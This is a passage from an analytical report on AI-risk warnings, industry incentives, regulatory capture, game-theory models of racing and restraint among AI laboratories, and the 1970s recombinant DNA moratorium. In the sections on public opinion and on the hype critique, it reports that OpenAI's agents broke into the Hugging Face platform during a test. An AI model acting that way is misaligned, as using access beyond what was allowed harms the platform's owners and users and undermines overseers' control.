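Altman has bluntly endorsed the claim that warnings accelerated AI. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Once Yudkowsky had turned against rapid development, he did not intend any of these effects.

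Some of the account is easy to corroborate. Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Altman has first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI. He has much less authority to say that Yudkowsky did *more than anyone*, because that would require comparing Yudkowsky with the engineers who made the technology work.

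Safety research also gave AI development a technical push. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by long-term safety, showed that people could train a system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. OpenAI later applied this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to language models. In a 2022 test, human judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model more than 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions and much easier to sell. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 led competitors to rush out their own products.

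Given these links, the warnings probably changed which companies led the field, and they may have brought the chatbot boom forward. The links do not show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google had a deep-learning group by 2011, an academic team in Toronto produced the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google researchers invented the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. None of that work depended on fear of superintelligence. Faster chips and the prospect of profit would probably have attracted investment to AI anyway, though perhaps a few years later.

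Cowen suggests judging the companies by what they spend on computing power. In September 2026, while executives were talking about slowing down, he observed that the race to invest in computing power was intensifying. The spending is good evidence that the companies expected to continue, but it does not show whether warnings, profits or rivalry drove them to spend.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

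On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the academics whose research had made deep learning possible.

The sentence gives no probability, does not distinguish accidents from misuse, and proposes no action. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about all those matters could sign it, but a chief executive could also sign it without changing anything at his company. It therefore called for even less restraint than the Asilomar principles.

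The statement helped make extinction a respectable subject for governments. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The statement was only partly responsible, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue and FLI's call for a pause had received wide coverage in March. The same publicity sharpened three criticisms of treating AI as a catastrophic hazard.

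### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

One criticism is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Companies might welcome the diversion because, according to an article in The Wire, drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harms and costs they already impose.

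Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe divert readers' concern from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and preregistered them by recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

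Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate ones, such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms overall.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this as evidence that people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about others too. It notes that Hoes announced the result with the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to be trying to promote fear of extinction. In the University of Zurich press release, she drew the narrower conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

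Her caution is sensible, because reading headlines in a survey is very different from following the news for years. The experiments also measured individual concern, while much of the criticism is about institutions. A legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect present harms even if every voter worried about both kinds of risk. The result is strong evidence against the psychological version of the distraction argument, but it doesn't test the institutional version.

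Raising concern is also different from moving people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the threat with their own lives. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more readily. Their paper tests messages for campaigners and does not try to repeat the Zurich experiments, but the two sets of findings are compatible, because headlines can make people more worried about extinction without making it their greatest worry.

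Public opinion became harder to divide in this way during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In a September discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that alarm about the incident merged with existing anger over data centres, and that left-wing critics who had suspected AI safety was an industry invention began to take it seriously. This is one journalist's interpretation, but it suggests that worries about present and future harms can strengthen each other politically too, at least after a visible incident.

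### Whether the warnings are advertising

The second criticism is that a warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power, since a model would have to be extraordinary to threaten civilisation. Mises Wire, which publishes free-market advocacy, applies this argument to OpenAI's refusal to release its GPT-2 model in full in 2019, to the extinction statement and to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. The investor Michael Burry called the warnings of 2026 "hype and puffery", according to *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026).

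Commercial motives cannot explain where the warnings came from. Good and Vinge had no AI model to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. An executive might still repeat a sincere academic's warning for selfish reasons, so when companies issue warnings, it is more useful to ask whether the warnings help them sell anything.

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings of catastrophe work as advertising. They can impress investors and attract staff who want to work on something important, but they can also frighten customers and voters. One critic, Baker, complained that Amodei had fed the public's negative view of AI, which contributed to opposition to data centres and made business harder for the whole industry (Fortune, 2026).

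David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and one of Anthropic's fiercest critics, made a related point in a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the market punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that after the Hugging Face break-in it was good business to trade some power for reliability. On that view, a company profits from fixing a danger, and a warning that the danger is not yet fixed should drive customers away. The hype argument is strongest for dangers that sound impressive but remain remote, and weaker for a fault in a product that customers already use.

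Goble observes that a real danger and a commercial advantage can exist together. Evidence of a selfish motive is a reason to look for confirmation from people without a stake in the company, but it does not show that the warning is false.

### Whether the warnings help leading companies write the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry takes over the regulation meant to control it and uses it for its own benefit at the public's expense. Critics of AI companies usually mean that an established company frightens the government into passing rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Econlib made this argument after Altman proposed to Congress in May 2023 that a new agency license the development of large AI models. Competitors would have needed official permission as well as capital. Reason (2025) made the same case against Amodei's support for regulation.

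Sacks made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic*, 2026) and argued that its lobbying threatened American start-ups. However, in May 2025 he had called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", while saying there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

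Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer for SB 53, which puts most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but it does not settle the matter for other proposals. A licence required of every developer of a large model would work more like the barrier Econlib describes, and a company could sincerely support both kinds of rule.

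The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. In the same way, people with honest fears about AI can provide moral cover for a company seeking an advantage. One person may even play both roles, so the critics' argument depends little on whether Amodei is sincere.

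The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied to the capture theorists that capture normally happens over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and most of them are wary of the industry, according to a summary in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Cowen, who writes a blog with Tabarrok, agrees that the standard model of capture does not fit. He thinks the founders mainly want to win in the market and are much less interested in controlling a regulator.

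Tabarrok's answer is persuasive about where the demand for rules came from, but less persuasive about how the rules are drafted. Even when public alarm puts a bill on the agenda, companies can shape its details in private. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that a senior Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" for a different reason. He argues that big business has no need to capture regulations that it originated.

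It also matters who controls inspections. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has ties to Anthropic through its funders. The article does not show that these ties altered any of METR's findings, but a regulator relying on METR would have good reason to ask about the ties.

Companies can also resist regulation by warning of capture, a tactic described in the LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture*. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others, rather than to overly strict rules. The interviews record expert opinion and do not measure industry's influence, but they suggest that capture can weaken or prevent regulation,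 the opposite of the effect Sacks describes.

In his September 2026 post, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without first asking for regulation, arguing that they could do so because they set the pace of AI. He wrote that slowing down would earn them goodwill, while refusing would show the public that their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's November delay of its next model partly met that demand. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay in which he asked Congress for binding rules, so both Sacks's supporters and his opponents could cite the essay as evidence for their views.

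## Why researchers who want restraint may still not hold back

People who sincerely want everyone to hold back may still go ahead, because the value of holding back depends on what others do. A company's refusal to slow down alone therefore may not mean that its warnings are insincere, although Sacks treated it as a sign that they were. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025), yet it has kept competing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps explain this behaviour.

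### Trust and temptation

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous line of work, without knowing what the other has decided. Each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 points if neither does. A laboratory that holds back alone gets 0, because it loses the credit for the work and the danger remains. The outcome depends on how many points a laboratory gets for going ahead while the other holds back.

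Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each laboratory, going ahead alone 3, both going ahead 2, and holding back alone 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average, and going ahead is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 2/3. Both laboratories want mutual restraint and neither would gain by breaking it, yet a laboratory that is only 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will go ahead. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The laboratories need trust, which they might build through public promises, visits to each other's premises or a record of keeping their word.

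If going ahead alone pays 5 instead, going ahead pays 2 + 3q on average, which is more than the 4q from holding back, whatever the value of q. Even a laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back does better by going ahead, so both go ahead and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and trust does not solve it, but penalties can. A fine of 1.5 points for going ahead would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 2 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

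Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma may want someone to impose a fine for defecting. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), binding safety standards can raise a product's safety and its two developers' profits, because each developer knows that the other must comply. A company may therefore ask for regulation without trying to capture it. But in the same model, a weak standard can lead one developer to cut its safety work, which leaves the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

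A penalty deters cheating only if the cheating is likely enough to be noticed. A signatory that cares only about its own interests will keep a pledge if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from breaking it. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the chance must exceed 25 per cent. If the only loss is damage to reputation worth 12, the chance must exceed about 83 per cent, and if that loss is 8, the signatory will break the pledge even if it is certain to be caught. A signatory may therefore keep a pledge while the gain from breaking it is small and break it when the gain grows, without having become less honest.

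### The unilateralist's curse

The laboratories in these examples go ahead for their own benefit. However, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that restraint can also fail in a group whose members care only about the common good. They imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. When any member can act alone, the decision falls to whoever judges the action most favourably, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

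Suppose an action is harmful and each of n actors wrongly goes ahead with independent probability p. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 per cent, this comes to about 23 per cent with 5 actors and 92 per cent with 50. To keep the chance at 5 per cent with 50 actors, each could make this mistake only about once in a thousand times. A growing field therefore becomes harder to restrain even if the newcomers are as careful as the founders. A single defector may be enough to break the restraint, as when He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

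The formula probably overstates the danger in a close-knit field, because its members' mistakes are not independent. Researchers who read the same journals tend to misjudge the same things. In the extreme case where all 50 always make the same mistake together, the chance that at least one goes ahead stays at 5 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be impossible if the evidence is itself dangerous. They can discount their own optimism by asking what they would believe if everyone else had decided against the action. Or they can defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote, which helps only if the losers accept the result. If five actors each have a 5 per cent chance of error, a vote reduces the chance of a mistake from 23 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, because at least three of them must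 err at once.

The curse can also work in reverse. When every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member may block something worthwhile. A moratorium that ends only when every laboratory agrees could therefore last too long.

The obvious objection to deferring to the group is that science owes a great deal to people who ignored their colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, but they concede that such actors may have done more good than harm overall. Their case for deference is therefore most convincing where a mistake would be irreversible and little would be lost by waiting.

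### How a race wears down precautions

Researchers usually decide how much care to take, rather than simply whether to stop or go ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

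A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, a team can make up for the widest possible gap in skill by dropping every precaution.

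Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it expects to lose ε/n. These balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

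Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

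Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but lowers it slightly when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

More surprisingly, teams in this model are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals', which seems to be an argument for secrecy. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If everyone knows the ranking, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

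That conclusion assumes that teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting and restraint harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's abilities is therefore dangerous when teams choose only once, but it helps firms that are monitoring each other's compliance with an agreement. Laboratories considering a pause are closer to the second situation.

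Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and when it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can persist, as in the stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that both firms' profits grow by 4 per cent a year if they race and by 2 per cent if they keep to the pace of safety research. Leaving aside any advantage over the rival, restraint pays only if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 2 per cent a year. Firms that counted only their own profits would race at a risk of 1 per cent a year, even if the disaster would also kill people with no share in those profits.

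The incentive to hold back is weaker still with more firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories, each of which counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and also fears losing a commercial prize. They finish the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed.

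The direction of two of his results is more informative than their size. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would fail, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. When every laboratory has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent.

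### Voluntary pledges with penalties

Some races may not need restraint. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs money and moves a team forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s stands for speed. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but a team that has worked unsafely may suffer a setback and lose everything.

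Suppose unsafe work is s = 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and teams copy whoever earns the most. If the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent, the extra speed is worth the risk to two unsafe teams. Between 33 per cent and 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent, both teams would be better off working safely, but unsafe work still spreads. Above 78 per cent, setbacks are so common that safe work spreads without enforcement. A rule therefore helps the teams only between 33 and 78 per cent.

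Regulators seldom know which range a new technology's risk is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, therefore added a pledge that teams could refuse. It takes effect only if both teams accept it. A team that then breaks it is punished with a loss of speed, but a team that openly refuses it is not punished.

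In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to offer the pledge, keep it if the rival also accepted, work unsafely if the rival refused, and punish cheats. Refusing gave a rival no advantage against a team using this strategy, because that team would then race too. At low risk, most teams refused the pledge and worked fast, which in this model is the best result for everyone. The pledge worked less well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, and some teams then made the pledge and broke it.

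The model supports pledges backed by penalties, but it does not apply easily to catastrophes. In the model, a setback ruins only the team that took the risk, so others can safely leave alone a team that openly refuses to sign. If the danger were an engineered epidemic, that team would endanger everyone. The winning strategy also relies on threatening to drop precautions whenever a rival refuses to sign, and carrying out that threat would increase the shared danger.

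People seem to match their rivals' behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play a similar race in pairs. The researchers expected people to take fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the rival had just chosen the unsafe option, and participants who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose it.

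These patterns come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, so they need confirmation. The rules of the game may also explain part of the effect of falling behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with language models as players, explains that only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. A losing player therefore has little reason to be careful. The same might be true of a struggling company with little left to lose, but not of one whose accident would harm its own staff and customers.

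### The argument from less careful rivals

Many people who accept that a technology is dangerous still oppose slowing down, because they expect less careful rivals to take the lead. Drexler's comparison with unilateral disarmament and Altman's 2015 email to Musk both relied on this argument. It holds only if rivals will not slow down too, restraint delays the careful laboratory enough to lose it the lead, the lead is worth having, and the laboratory will stay careful while it races.

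In the models, rivals do not always carry on when one laboratory holds back. Gan finds that a small act of restraint by one laboratory leads the others to slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and to speed up if it is small. Even when they slow down, they do so only part of the way, so one laboratory achieves much less alone than a common rule would. In the experiment with human players, a rival's safe choice made participants more likely to switch to safe play. These results suggest that restraint can spread among competitors who can see what the others are doing, but they offer little reassurance about a rival who works in secret.

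How much restraint delays research depends on its form. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article about competition between countries, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites on this point concerns environmental regulation, so it is indirect evidence about AI. His argument is plausible for guidelines on how to work safely, but it doesn't apply to a moratorium, which is designed to delay research.

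Abiri also doubts that leads last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If any lead disappears within months, a laboratory gains very little by giving up safety for speed. But a laboratory that is two months ahead would also lose that lead if it paused for six. Abiri's figures therefore weaken the case for racing to secure a permanent advantage more than the fear of falling behind.

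The weakest premise is that a careful laboratory will stay careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a laboratory that races to stay narrowly ahead gives up much of the care that was supposed to justify its leadership. Rivals also tend to disagree about which of them is the careful one. If Cowen's account is right, Altman, Amodei and Musk each think their own victory would be best, and at least two of them are wrong.

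Racing can also increase the danger no matter who wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between countries would leave less time to make AI systems safe, make it harder for the countries to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy. It adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Whether a laboratory should hold back can depend heavily on how its rival would respond. Suppose that a careful laboratory can race and stay ahead, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If it holds back and its rival does not, the careless rival wins and the chance rises to 30 per cent. If both hold back, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The careful laboratory is right to race if the rival is certain to carry on. But if the rival has an even chance of following its example, holding back gives an average chance of disaster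 of 17.5 per cent, and it remains safer than racing as long as the probability that the rival will follow exceeds 40 per cent. A laboratory that cites its rivals as a reason to go ahead is therefore relying on an estimate of how they would respond, which it could improve by asking them or by offering to pause if they do too.

In some research, being first does not by itself protect against less careful rivals. A biologist who makes a dangerous virus before a less careful colleague does not prevent the colleague from making it later, and publishing the method may help the colleague do so. In such cases, the argument from rivals applies only if the early work produces a defence, such as a vaccine, ready before anyone releases the virus.

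## Pausing experiments in genetic engineering and influenza research

Biologists have twice paused research and, as far as anyone knows, kept to the pause, although nobody inspected laboratories or fined defectors. Game theory gives little reason to expect a pause to hold under those conditions. Molecular biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, which led within two years to rules that most researchers accepted. Influenza researchers stopped work on airborne forms of a bird flu virus in 2012. That pause ended without agreement, and US administrations have changed the rules for such work several times since.

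### Berg's experiment and the 1974 moratorium

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1970 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg proposed such a project to a graduate student, Janet Mertz. The plan was to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus linked to cancer, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, then put the result into bacteria. The obvious host was *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut. Mertz described the project at a summer course in 1971, and Robert Pollack, who was helping teach it, telephoned Berg to talk him out of the project, according to Cook-Deegan in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission.

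Berg was annoyed and found the danger hard to believe, but he consulted colleagues and gave up the step that would have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, reports that Pollack later said he would probably have explained the danger away if his own work had been at stake. Berg and other leading biologists noticed that their colleagues likewise tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

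One laboratory's decision to hold back mattered less once others could easily use the technique. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a way to join DNA from any two organisms with little skill or special equipment. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published their letter to the Academy in the journal *Science*. The Academy set up a committee led by Berg. By then other scientists were asking for *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had abandoned, and that he was "really shocked".

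The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself, which might spread a cancer-causing gene through bacteria living in people. Grace counts three types of delayed experiment, but the committee asked researchers only to weigh carefully a third type, which would join animal DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

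The moratorium was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards of the new molecules or found ways to stop them from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They had kept the list of experiments short partly because they thought other scientists would be more likely to accept a short one. Several of them, including Boyer, were leaders in the work they proposed to pause.

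### Asilomar's classes of risk

About 150 participants, 60 of them from outside the United States, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they published nothing until it was over. The lawyer Alex Capron remembers scientists queuing for the payphone to tell colleagues about advances they had just heard of. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he recalls that the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but the participants were mostly excited about the work.

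Berg saw no consensus forming in the first three days. On the last evening, lawyers explained what might happen to scientists and universities if an experiment harmed somebody, and Berg later told Grace that some of the scientists "blanched". The organisers still expected to lose a vote and hoped to avoid one. Participants insisted on voting, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the proposals.

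The conference recommended that most of the work go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four classes:

| Risk class | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
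| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air into the room, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that might create an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

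The precautions in the first two rows are examples of *physical containment*, which keeps microbes inside the laboratory. *Biological containment* is a second barrier in case the first fails. The conference proposed that researchers use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, with plasmids and viruses that could not spread to other bacteria.

If the two barriers fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and that one escaped bacterium in 100 million survives. The chance that a given bacterium does both is 1 in 100 trillion. If the bacteria are a hundred times hardier than expected, the chance rises to 1 in a trillion. The weakened bacteria that researchers developed were in fact hardier than they had believed. The calculation also does not hold if a single mistake defeats both barriers,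 for example if someone accidentally uses an ordinary strain and then pours it down a sink.

The conference participants wanted researchers to postpone some experiments until they had better containment. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The participants expected to start with strict precautions and relax them as evidence came in.

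### The NIH guidelines

As soon as the conference ended, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. He thought it urgent to let research resume, so he did not wait for the environmental impact statement, which the NIH finished in October 1977, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the guidelines.

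The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, and the NIH paid for most of the research they covered, so hardly any American university laboratory could ignore them. Restraint at these laboratories had been purely voluntary for only a short time. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over a few years to turn the rules into law, but none passed. Berg believes that Congress lost interest once it saw the technology's commercial prospects. As researchers gathered evidence of safety, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, which by 2015 placed few limits on recombinant DNA work.

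The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, was less willing to leave the matter to scientists. It paused the research and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After hearing 75 hours of testimony, the board concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the city council wrote almost all of the board's recommendations into law, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports.

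### How well researchers complied

Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both find that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium, although many scientists had protested against it. Cook-Deegan writes only that no violations "are known to have occurred", which is a better wording because nobody inspected the laboratories. Still, a scientist who broke the moratorium could have claimed credit only by publishing the result, which would have revealed the breach. Waiting also required little sacrifice, because the conference lifted the pause on most of the work after seven months.

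The guidelines lasted much longer and covered many more experiments, and researchers sometimes broke them. The best-known case occurred at the University of California, San Francisco, in early 1977. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for another gene. The laboratory had learned of the committee's approval by telephone, and Cook-Deegan concludes that both men had misunderstood the rule.

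Their conduct after the mistake is harder to judge. In October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. Cook-Deegan gives two dates for when they realised it, 4 February and 1 March, but Ullrich did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, so neither date fits the claim well. Ullrich then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. His superiors announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which a journalist revealed in September. By then, other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under the strict rules, since a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments.

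The uncertified plasmid turned out to be safer than its replacement, so the breach created no real hazard, but it may have given the San Francisco group an advantage over competitors who followed the rules. In 1995 a federal judge hearing a patent case questioned whether the university and the NIH had investigated properly, although his ruling was still under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

In December 1977, the NIH withheld recombinant DNA funds from Charles Thomas at Harvard because it had no safety agreement on file for his laboratory, as Dahl (1977) reported in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*. Thomas had helped write the guidelines while openly calling the dangers imaginary, which drew suspicion to him. Investigators found that he had misled Harvard's safety committee about his grants but had never broken the safety rules. He still lost access to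 the money for five months.

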